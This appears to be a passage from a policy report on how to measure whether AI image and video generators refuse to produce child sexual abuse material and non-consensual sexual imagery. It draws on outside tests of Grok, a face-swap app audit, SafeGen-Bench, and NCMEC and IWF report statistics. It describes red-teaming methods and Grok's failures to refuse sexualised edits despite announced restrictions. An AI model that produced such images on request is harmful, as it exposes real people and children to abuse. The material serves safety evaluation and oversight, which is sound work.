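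That arrangement still depends on the company finding out. eSafety (2026) says that "model distribution platforms" may also have to use technologies, "if appropriate", to disrupt and deter the sharing of such material. If either detection method holds up in larger trials, hosts will find it harder to argue that no lawful technology exists for checking what a LoRA does.

Screening also creates a legal risk for hosts. The UK's image-generator offence exempts hosts that don't know what a stored file is, so a host that screens every upload could lose protection that a less careful competitor keeps. Lawmakers who want hosts to screen may have to require it, or at least explain what a host should do about a file with a high score and no other evidence against it.

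Removing a model from one site may not achieve much. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users moved thousands of models that imitated real people to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them. Those models weren't necessarily specialised for CSAM, but the same could happen with models that are. Hosts could share fingerprints of models they had removed, as they do for known abuse images. Mai and colleagues consider current methods for fingerprinting models immature, particularly for altered models.

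Both detectors also recognise kinds of subject rather than specific people, so a family that suspects a LoRA reproduces their child's likeness can't use either one to check.

### Specialised, capable or willing

Suriyakumar told Zewe that hosts and police can use Gaussian probing to test whether a model is "capable of generating CSAM". His paper makes the narrower claim that the method tests whether someone trained a particular LoRA directly on such material, which is evidence of specialisation.

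Specialisation could matter in court, since the UK offence depends on a tool's purpose. But Mai and colleagues leave open how much evidence of specialisation would establish intent. A 2% false alarm rate may be tolerable for choosing which files to examine first but would be worrying in a criminal trial.

A general-purpose model may be able to produce CSAM through concept fusion without specialising in it. Neither team has tested whether its method can detect this capability. Suriyakumar and colleagues hope to try Gaussian probing on base models, but they expect a shortage of labelled examples. There are thousands of LoRAs to learn from but far fewer base models, and finding out which base models can produce CSAM would normally require the illegal test that the method is meant to avoid.

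Even a reliable test of capability wouldn't show whether a hosted service refuses prohibited requests. Suppose two companies run the same model, but one checks every prompt and finished image and the other checks nothing. Gaussian probing would give the same result for both, because it tests only the model, not the safeguards around it. Outsiders usually couldn't run it on a commercial service, because the company keeps the model's parameters private.

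## Deployed services tested and sampled from outside

Outsiders who can't inspect a hosted model can still study its output by collecting images that users have generated and published, or by sending lawful requests of their own and counting how many succeed. In January 2026, researchers and journalists used both methods on Grok, xAI's chatbot. Their work is an important part of the public evidence on how the safeguards on Grok's image generator performed, because xAI does not appear to have published safety results for it.

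### Grok and one-click editing

In late December 2025 Elon Musk announced that users of his social network, X, could click once to have Grok edit images posted there. Some used it to undress people in photographs, including children.

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a warning from X's Safety account that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. The German broadcaster DW quotes a reply from Grok that CSAM is "illegal and prohibited". X's warning was a rule for users, and a chatbot's reply doesn't commit the company that runs it, so neither statement was a promise that Grok would refuse.

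According to DW, Reuters reviewed the public requests sent to Grok during one ten-minute period in early January and counted 102 attempts to edit photographs to show people in bikinis. Grok typically refused to generate nude images but would edit photographs to show people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a newsletter article. A safeguard that blocks only nudity allows much of the content that large developers say they prohibit.

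The dates below come mainly from Ofcom, Digital Policy Alert and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Use of Grok's image feature surges after Musk's announcement |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X |
| 9 January | X limits the feature to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
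| 14 January | X adds technical restrictions on editing people to undress them |
| 26 January | The European Commission announces its own investigation into X |
| 3 February | Reuters publishes its test of Grok; Ofcom explains that its case does not cover xAI |
| 17 February | Ofcom announces an audit of X and Grok using its own accounts |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation |
| 3 December | The Commission's investigation is still under way |

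The first restriction let fewer people use the feature and perhaps made them easier to identify, but it was not really a safeguard because it did not check what paying users asked for.

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X's content restrictions of 14 January blocked, worldwide, edits showing "real people in revealing clothing". X blocked newly generated images of this kind only in places where they were illegal, and it did not specify those places. Such a rule depends on the company knowing where the user is and what the local law prohibits.

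### Counting what users had published

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, studied the images that Grok produced and posted on X from 29 December to 8 January. There were about 4.6 million, and the group estimated how many were sexualised in four steps:

1. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images.
2. An AI tool picked out photorealistic, sexualised images of people.
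3. Software helped to find those that showed children, and staff checked them to confirm that the person was clearly under 18.
4. The group scaled up the counts to the full 4.6 million.

| | Images in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of anyone | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images, likely of children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The estimate of 23,338 is based on 101 sampled images, each representing about 231 published ones. If the sample was random, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Even the low end averages more than one image a minute over 11 days.

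Chance matters much less for the larger estimate, where the AI tool's mistakes are the main problem. The tool had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score of 95% could mean perfect recall and about 90% precision, in which case the tool counted too many images and the true total was about 2.7 million. It could also mean perfect precision and about 90% recall, in which case the tool counted too few and the true total was about 3.3 million. Both totals assume that the tool worked as well on this sample as it did when the group scored it.

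Other sources of error could make the count of children, 23,000, too low. Staff checked for false alarms only among the images that the software had found, so any children it missed were not counted. The count also left out teenagers who were not clearly under 18. The researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, which may have affected how they handled the most serious images.

The definition of "sexualised" could instead raise the count, because it covers sexual poses and situations but also anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. An ordinary picture of a child in a swimming costume could therefore be included, even if nobody had asked Grok to change the clothes. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as CSAM, but the Center does not. Some probably were, but nobody has published an estimate of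 how many.

The group also did not collect the requests or the original photographs, so it can't say how many images were edits, how many showed someone who had consented, or how many started from a picture that was already sexualised.

A second analysis, which *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* attributes to Bloomberg's reporting, found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a 24-hour period. The Center's estimate averages about 11,400 an hour. The two analyses may have used different definitions or covered different parts of Grok's output. Both figures are very large, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat either as exact.

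Sampling carries much less legal risk than red teaming because the researchers collect images that already exist and never prompt the model to make new ones. Some risk remains, since someone who downloads 20,000 pictures from a service with this problem may end up possessing CSAM.

The method also works only if users' images are public. Grok posted the images it generated publicly on X, but most image services show a picture only to the person who requested it. An outsider could not repeat this study on ChatGPT, or on images that people generate privately with Grok.

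The main limitation of sampling published images is that the sample contains no refusals, so it can't show how often a model refuses. 23,000 sexualised images of children could mean that Grok fulfilled half of 46,000 requests for them or refused 99% of 2.3 million. The harm would be the same in both cases, but the safeguards would be much stronger in the second. Developers' tests measure how often safeguards fail, but not how much harm results. OpenAI, for example, publishes failure rates on hostile prompts but not how many such prompts it receives.

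The study period ended the day before X limited the feature to paying users, so the study provides a baseline but can't show whether X's restrictions worked. A second sample of 20,000 taken afterwards would have been large enough to test this. If the share of images showing sexualised children had halved, the researchers would have expected to find about 50 instead of 101, a difference too large to put down to chance.

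### Reuters' test with its own reporters

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot after X had announced curbs on Grok's public output. The six men and three women, in the United States and the UK, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's reprint, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives the dates and the first set of results.

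| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Requests that produced a sexualised image | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In many requests, the reporters told Grok that the person in the photograph did not consent. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, they also warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. The people in the photographs were in fact colleagues taking part in the test, so Reuters could check how Grok responded to an apparent lack of consent without abusing anyone.

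The first round began on the day X added its restrictions, so some requests may have reached Grok before the restrictions had taken full effect. That can't explain why Grok still fulfilled two-thirds of the requests in the second round, almost two weeks later. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance, and it would be hard to interpret anyway unless the reporters had made the same requests both times.

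Reporters with no special access succeeded in 74 of 98 attempts, which shows that the announced restrictions did not reliably prevent sexualised images of non-consenting adults. The percentages don't estimate how often Grok failed in ordinary use, because the reporters chose their requests to find out whether and when it would fail. A different set of requests would have given a different rate.

X had announced that Grok would stop generating sexualised images in public posts. X could keep that promise while Grok continued to produce the same images in private, so someone who checked only public posts might conclude that the problem was solved.

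The Reuters test did not measure how often Grok refused to sexualise minors, because everyone in the photographs was an adult. Grok might have had a separate age check that blocked pictures of children, or one that missed teenagers. Reuters could not lawfully have made the same requests with photographs of a child, even if the child and a parent had agreed. The Center's sample included sexualised images of apparent children that were posted on X before the restrictions, but neither study measured how Grok handled requests involving children afterwards.

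Later reporting has the same limitation. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit material still on Grok's platform. The investigation concerned adults, and its finding does not show that Grok was still generating such images, because a service can block every new request and still leave last winter's images online.

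### The official investigations

Officials generally welcomed X's January announcement. Ofcom (2026) called it "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. The Independent reports that the Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok. Both did so before Reuters published its results. The European Commission, which opened its case on 26 January, was more cautious and promised to assess the changes carefully.

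Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns X as a place where people encounter illegal content. It examines whether X properly assessed the risk of such content and met the Online Safety Act's duties on CSAM and intimate image abuse. X could breach these duties even if Grok refused most requests, and it could comply with them while Grok still generated images that only the requester saw.

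On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) set out the limits of the Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom concluded that xAI, which makes the generator, was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Ofcom is therefore investigating the company that distributed the images, not xAI.

Two weeks later Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers would use X and Grok during February and March through accounts and devices it controlled. Parliament had not yet passed the testing defence, so the researchers presumably had to avoid requesting illegal images, as Reuters did. Ofcom's October update on the case does not give the audit's results.

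That update narrowed the investigation. Ofcom had found that users who had not proved they were adults could still access some pornography on X in certain circumstances. X changed this immediately. Ofcom then stopped assessing X's duties to protect children from harmful content so it could concentrate on illegal content, and it made no finding on those duties. CSAM and intimate image abuse remain part of the case.

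Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would formally set out its evidence for a breach. It promised another update before the end of 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw or internet providers to block the site.

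The EU case falls under the Digital Services Act, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the Commission itself enforces these duties, which apply to services that 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, weeks before the Grok scandal, but that fine was for breaches of transparency rules, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026).

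Vergnolle argues that the Act's rules on systemic risk should have helped to prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of the rules it has. The lack of a decision after more than ten months supports her complaint about enforcement. But that Act applies to X as a platform, while the AI Act's new prohibitions apply directly to companies that provide generators. Those prohibitions took effect only on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the images appeared, so Europe seems to have needed both new rules and better enforcement.

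The Digital Services Act may become more relevant to other generators. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a very large search engine, but it is unclear how far a search engine's duties extend to pictures the same service creates.

Mai and colleagues note that the US federal offence concerning fake intimate images of adults covers only distribution. On X, creation and distribution happened together because Grok posted the result publicly. This raises the question of who distributed the image, since the user requested it but Grok's account published it.

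Minnesota's ban on nudification services, passed in April 2026, would avoid that question because it applies to whoever controls the service. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) describe it as the first such state law and expect it may test whether such a ban can survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

### An audit of 155 face-swap apps

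Grok attracted attention because it is famous and its output was public. Daffalla and colleagues looked at phone apps that few people would think to investigate. These apps put one person's face on another person's body and are usually advertised for making funny pictures of friends, but they can also nudify someone if the picture that supplies the body shows a nude one.

A search of Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" found 420 apps. Many had no such feature, worked only with pictures supplied by the developer, or did not work at all. That left 155 that let users combine any two photographs.

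The researchers tested each app with four pairs of images, covering men and women with lighter and darker skin. Each pair consisted of a clothed person's face and a nude adult body. All the pictures were AI-generated, and the researchers checked that they did not depict real people. They counted an app as safe if it refused all four pairs and as unsafe if it completed all four. When an app gave only a vague error, they tried again with clothed pictures to see whether it was blocking nudity or was broken.

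| | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all four | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Completed some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

The difference between the stores is unlikely to be due to chance. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that it may reflect policy, because Google requires apps with generative AI to prevent prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule of this kind. Most apps from Google's store still failed.

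Four pairs are enough to identify an app with no filter, since an app that blocked half of all nude images would let all four through only 6% of the time. Refusing all four is weaker evidence that a filter works, because an app that missed one nude image in five would still do so about 41% of the time. The researchers behaved like ordinary users and did not try to get around any filter, so some of the 30 "safe" apps might fail against someone who did.

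Of the 16 apps with inconsistent filters, eight failed only on pictures of people with darker skin and three only on pictures of people with lighter skin. Eleven apps are too few to establish a bias, but the pattern resembles the racial gap in OpenAI's CSAM classifier and is worth testing on a larger sample.

Written policies did not predict which apps were safe. Of the unsafe apps, 33% had terms that prohibited sexually explicit content, compared with 37% of the safe ones. Some apps warned against uploading sexually explicit pictures but completed the swap anyway. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones. None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned nudification, so a store that removes only the apps advertising it would miss all 109.

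Most of the developers received the pictures. Among the 98 apps whose privacy policies mentioned face data, 81 processed it on remote computers and 17 on the user's phone. An operator that receives both photographs could check them for nudity before combining them. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, said in Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* that the scale of the problem was "pretty surprising" but the reasons for it were less so: neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

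The audit used only adults, but it bears more directly on children than Reuters' test does. An app that accepts a nude body with any face evidently has no effective nudity filter. Unless it separately checks the age of the person in the uploaded photograph, nothing would stop someone from using a classmate's. Daffalla and colleagues did not test for such a check, but a developer who left out a nudity filter is unlikely to have built an age detector, which is much harder to make.

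The 70% is a share of apps, not of users or images, and it applies only to this kind of app. The researchers used one search term and left out apps that swap faces only in videos or live camera images. Some apps may also recognise AI-generated pictures and treat them differently from real photographs.

Of the 109 unsafe apps, 61 charged for face swaps, so the researchers had to pay some of the businesses they were investigating. They donated to a nonprofit to offset these payments. They recommend that app stores run such tests themselves by periodically red teaming a sample of image apps. They also want lawmakers to protect good-faith testers who use AI-generated nude images, because this method may carry legal risk under the TAKE IT DOWN Act even though it involves no children or real people.

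### Testing as a teenage user

Outside testers can also vary the apparent user, as Ekō did with its teenagers' accounts on Sora 2. Testers used the accounts to generate 22 harmful videos, and Ekō reported that basic requests were enough. Some videos reinforced racial stereotypes the testers had not requested. None of the findings concerned sexual content depicting minors.

Ekō reported no number of failed attempts, so the 22 videos could have come from 25 requests or from 2,500.

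Within minutes of joining, the accounts also received recommendations for antisemitic, racist and violent videos that other people had made. A test of refusals would have missed this, because a service can refuse everything a teenager asks for and still show them harmful material made by someone else. For sexual content depicting minors, the equivalent failure would be a video that gets past the filters once and then reaches thousands of people through recommendations.

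### A benchmark for video

Reuters' and Ekō's tests would be hard to repeat exactly on other services. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with a common scoring method, lets researchers compare models directly. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for generators that turn a still picture and a written instruction into a video. Many of its 392 cases pair a picture and an instruction that are each harmless but produce something harmful together.

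The cases cover ten categories, including violence, self-harm, privacy and sexual content. Ma and colleagues ran them on three open-weight and two commercial models, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o look at frames from each video and rate how unsafe the video was. Lower scores are better, but they don't show what percentage of videos broke a rule.

| | Three open-weight models | Two commercial models |
|---|---|---|
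| Average unsafety score, all categories | 31.0 to 44.5 | 17.1 and 24.7 |
| Unsafety score, sexual content | 34.3 to 51.3 | 19.0 and 42.0 |

The commercial models were safer on average, as expected of services that block some requests. But one scored 42.0 on sexual content, worse than the best open-weight model, so a good overall average does not rule out a poor result in the category that matters most.

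Some of the apparent safety may be due to limited ability. The model with the best average safety score also had the lowest quality score and often did not follow instructions well. A model that can't draw what the user describes will rarely draw anything prohibited, so its safety score could get worse as the model improves. Ma and colleagues therefore report quality alongside safety, but OpenAI's and Google's cards do not include quality scores with their safety results.

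The benchmark also tested one filter that checked only the instruction and another that checked only the starting picture. In seven of the ten categories, these filters failed about 80% of the time. They did better on sexual content, self-harm and privacy, where the wording of the request more often revealed the intent. Checking both together, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT Images 2.5, should catch more of the remaining cases, but the benchmark did not test a combined filter.

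SafeGen-Bench has no category for sexual content involving minors, and its commercial models date from 2024, so its scores are of little use for judging the services people use now. Researchers could lawfully adapt the format to test companies' restrictions on ordinary pictures of children. For example, they could pair AI-generated family photographs with innocent instructions and check whether a service that claims not to animate children refuses. They could not use it to test the combinations of image and instruction that those restrictions are meant to prevent.

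## What hotline reports can show

Hotlines can lawfully examine the abuse images that outside testers have to avoid. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the UK and NCMEC in the US both publish counts of AI-related material, but they count different things, and most of the reports in NCMEC's best-known figure don't involve generated images. Campaigners and journalists often cite these counts as evidence that generators are unsafe.

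### Images, web pages and reports

The IWF takes reports from the public and also searches the web itself. Its analysts check whether the material is illegal under UK law. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that they identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 they found in all of 2025. The new figure covers only six months, so the monthly average almost tripled, from 376 to about 1,050.

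The figure includes only still images, but the IWF has also seen marked growth in video, according to *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році вже* (2026) from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Most of the children appeared to be between 7 and 13, well below the age at which minors are hard to tell from adults, so the analysts' age judgments are probably fairly reliable. The IWF's legal test is much narrower than the definition used for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children from Grok.

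NCMEC mostly learns of material through reports from others. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 21.3 million reports that year, about 99% of them from companies, which must report CSAM they become aware of. Analysts label the files by type of content and estimated age of the child, and software recognises the same files if they arrive again. NCMEC adds a file's fingerprint to the list it shares with companies only after analysts have reviewed it at least three times.

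If a web page displays 40 generated images, three of which are duplicates, a hotline could count one page, 40 images or 37 unique images. If somebody uploads all 40 to a social network, the company might send NCMEC one report about the user or 40 reports about the files. In 2025 companies submitted 29.4 million images to NCMEC, of which 13.9 million were unique. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

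### What the 1.5 million reports were about

NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 figure.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies found in other training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
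| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | Over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | Over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | Over 133,000 |

These categories add up to about 1.43 million of the 1.5 million reports, and rounding may explain the difference. About three-quarters of the 1.5 million came from companies checking their training data, which the Safety by Design commitments call for.

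Nearly all of Amazon's reports were also mistakes. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had since confirmed only 4,376 of its 1,098,047 reports as CSAM, or about one in 250. It retracted the rest. Amazon had matched files against known abuse images, which is usually a reliable method, but it had deliberately set what a spokesperson called an "over-inclusive threshold" (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, 2026).

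Removing the retracted reports lowers the 2025 total from 22 times the 2024 figure to six times, or about 400,000.

Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. She blames the confusion partly on NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for old abuse images in training data, newly generated images, text requests and uploads. NCMEC replied that it was modernising the form, but that companies decide how much detail to give. Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their digital fingerprints.

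Some people who work on the subject share this misunderstanding. Zewe describes the 1.5 million as reports of AI-generated CSAM, and Kale and colleagues describe NCMEC's figure for early 2025 similarly.

### Refused, blocked or generated

NCMEC's breakdown doesn't show how many reports followed a refused or blocked request, or how many concerned an image that a model actually generated. The category of 7,000 reports covers both people who generated CSAM and people who only possessed it. The 30,000 reports of attempts could include both failed and successful attempts.

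The category of 145,000 is the hardest to interpret. Image editors normally need an instruction, so "without text prompts included" may mean that the company left the prompt out of its report, not that the user never wrote one. "Engage" is also vague, and may include serious crimes that don't create a new image. For example, OpenAI has found users uploading CSAM and asking ChatGPT to describe it.

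NCMEC combines these three categories in its count of more than 182,000 reports involving offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. The total is a reasonable measure of how often companies notice such behaviour, but it is not a count of failures to refuse.

NCMEC separately counts files that its staff judged to be AI-generated, which included more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025. These are at least generated files, but a company may have found them on a social network or in cloud storage, long after someone made them with an unknown model. Companies labelled only about 11,000 files as AI-generated in the same period, so a count based on their labels would have missed most of the files that NCMEC's staff identified.

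Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC in June to define a "generative AI nexus" and to count reports involving chatbots separately from those involving generated CSAM, including images from nudification tools. NCMEC does not appear to have published a reply. Even a full reply would leave out the main missing information, whether the systems had refused, because he did not ask for it.

### More reports, fewer images

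A model can refuse a request without anyone at the company noticing, unless a separate monitor flags it. Better monitoring can therefore produce more reports while the model produces fewer abuse images, as in this invented example:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share refused | 90% | 99% |
| Abuse images generated | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of requests noticed and reported | 20% | 80% |
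| Reports to NCMEC | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Reports can quadruple while the number of abuse images falls by 90% if a company strengthens its monitoring and its refusals at the same time. A company that weakens both could appear to have solved the problem because its reports may fall.

According to WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, OpenAI filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026. The company reports uploads and requests as well as generated images, so a request that ChatGPT refused can add to the total. It may also file several reports about the same user or file, and follow-up reports about serious cases. More users, more abuse, better detection and more thorough reporting could all have contributed to the increase, and OpenAI doesn't publish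 the figures needed to separate their effects.

xAI's total is equally ambiguous. In a letter for the company, Fernández (2026) counts over 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 by 22 April 2026, about three times the previous daily rate. This period includes the Grok scandal, so worse abuse is one obvious explanation. But by 10 January xAI had also resubmitted reports about 28,255 users with more complete information, and the letter doesn't make clear whether the 2026 total includes them.

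Meta files more reports than any of its peers. It attributes this to its investment in detection and denies that the problem is worse on its apps. Meta has an interest in saying so, but its explanation for the high numbers is plausible. Its total alone isn't enough to tell whether the problem is worse on its apps.

Changes in reporting procedure can also change the totals. OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint recommends combining reports about the same user or incident, which would help investigators and reduce the count without preventing any abuse. Amazon now has people check its matches from the public web before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. NCMEC's AI-related total could therefore fall sharply in 2026 even if people misuse generators more.

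### Which model made an image

A found image can be used as evidence about a company's safeguards only if the generator that made it is known. Neither hotline's headline figures separate images made with open-weight models from those made on hosted services. Kale and colleagues say that most AI-generated abuse imagery comes from open-source models, but give no percentage.

NCMEC's reports can't supply that percentage, because they overrepresent companies that monitor their users. A person who runs an open-weight model at home may generate thousands of images without anyone reporting them. NCMEC learns of the images only if they later reach a platform that detects them, a member of the public reports them, or police seize the computer. The IWF's searches depend less on monitoring by generator companies, but they still miss images that people keep private.

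Provenance marks, which record where an image came from, could help with attribution. One kind is a signed record attached to the file, usually in the C2PA format, that can name the tool that made the image. It is easy to read but easy to lose, since a screenshot does not copy it. Another kind is an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that special software can detect. It can survive some copying and compression, although a determined person may be able to remove it.

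Kale and colleagues see these marks as a form of feedback, because if hotlines know which models are producing abuse images, developers and policymakers know which safeguards to repair. Amazon uses both kinds of mark on its own image models and offers a watermark detector. It says it knows of no case in which its models generated CSAM. NCMEC could check this without generating any images, by running the detector on the 158,000 files its staff have labelled. If the detector wrongly recognised one unmarked file in 10,000, the check would produce about 16 false matches, so a handful of matches would need further investigation.

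Finding no matches would be weaker evidence, because offenders could have removed the marks, or the hotline might never have received the images that Amazon's models made. If only careful developers mark their images, hotlines can trace failures only to them, which unfairly makes developers that mark nothing appear to have no failures.

Marks are least reliable for open-weight models, because anyone who controls the model can switch off the marking or train it away. Kale and colleagues want researchers to build models whose image quality collapses if someone removes the watermark. They also want marks that show which parts of a picture AI has changed, since offenders sometimes edit photographs of real abuse. A mark that applies to the whole file could lead investigators to dismiss such a picture as synthetic when it shows a real child who needs help.

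Correctly matching an image or video to its generator doesn't explain why the safeguards failed. The user may have bypassed a safeguard that the company has since fixed, or used another business's app with weaker checks. The company would need the date and its own records to find out which.

### Judging one company by its reports

A single report can be strong evidence that the safeguards failed at least once if it includes the prompt, the generated file and proof that the user received it. Calculating a failure rate would also require the company to disclose how many prohibited requests it received, including those it detected only later.

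A low count is much harder to interpret. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but just over 300 submitted reports in 2025. Some of the rest may have had nothing to report, and some may not have looked. The operator of a nudification app has little reason to report its own customers.

NCMEC's data are more useful for judging whether companies report properly. More than 90% of xAI's reports in 2025 originally contained too little user information for police to act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Invoke, a Safety by Design signatory, filed 2,838 reports with NCMEC, none of which had usable location information. xAI has since improved its reports and now includes image prompts where applicable. The prompts should help NCMEC see what a user asked for, but they may not show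 how Grok responded.

A small change to the form would make the counts far more informative about refusals. For each report involving a generator, the company could state whether the system refused the request, blocked a finished image or delivered one. NCMEC could then publish the three totals for each company, so readers could tell a rise in refused requests from a rise in delivered abuse images. The totals would still leave out requests the company failed to notice.
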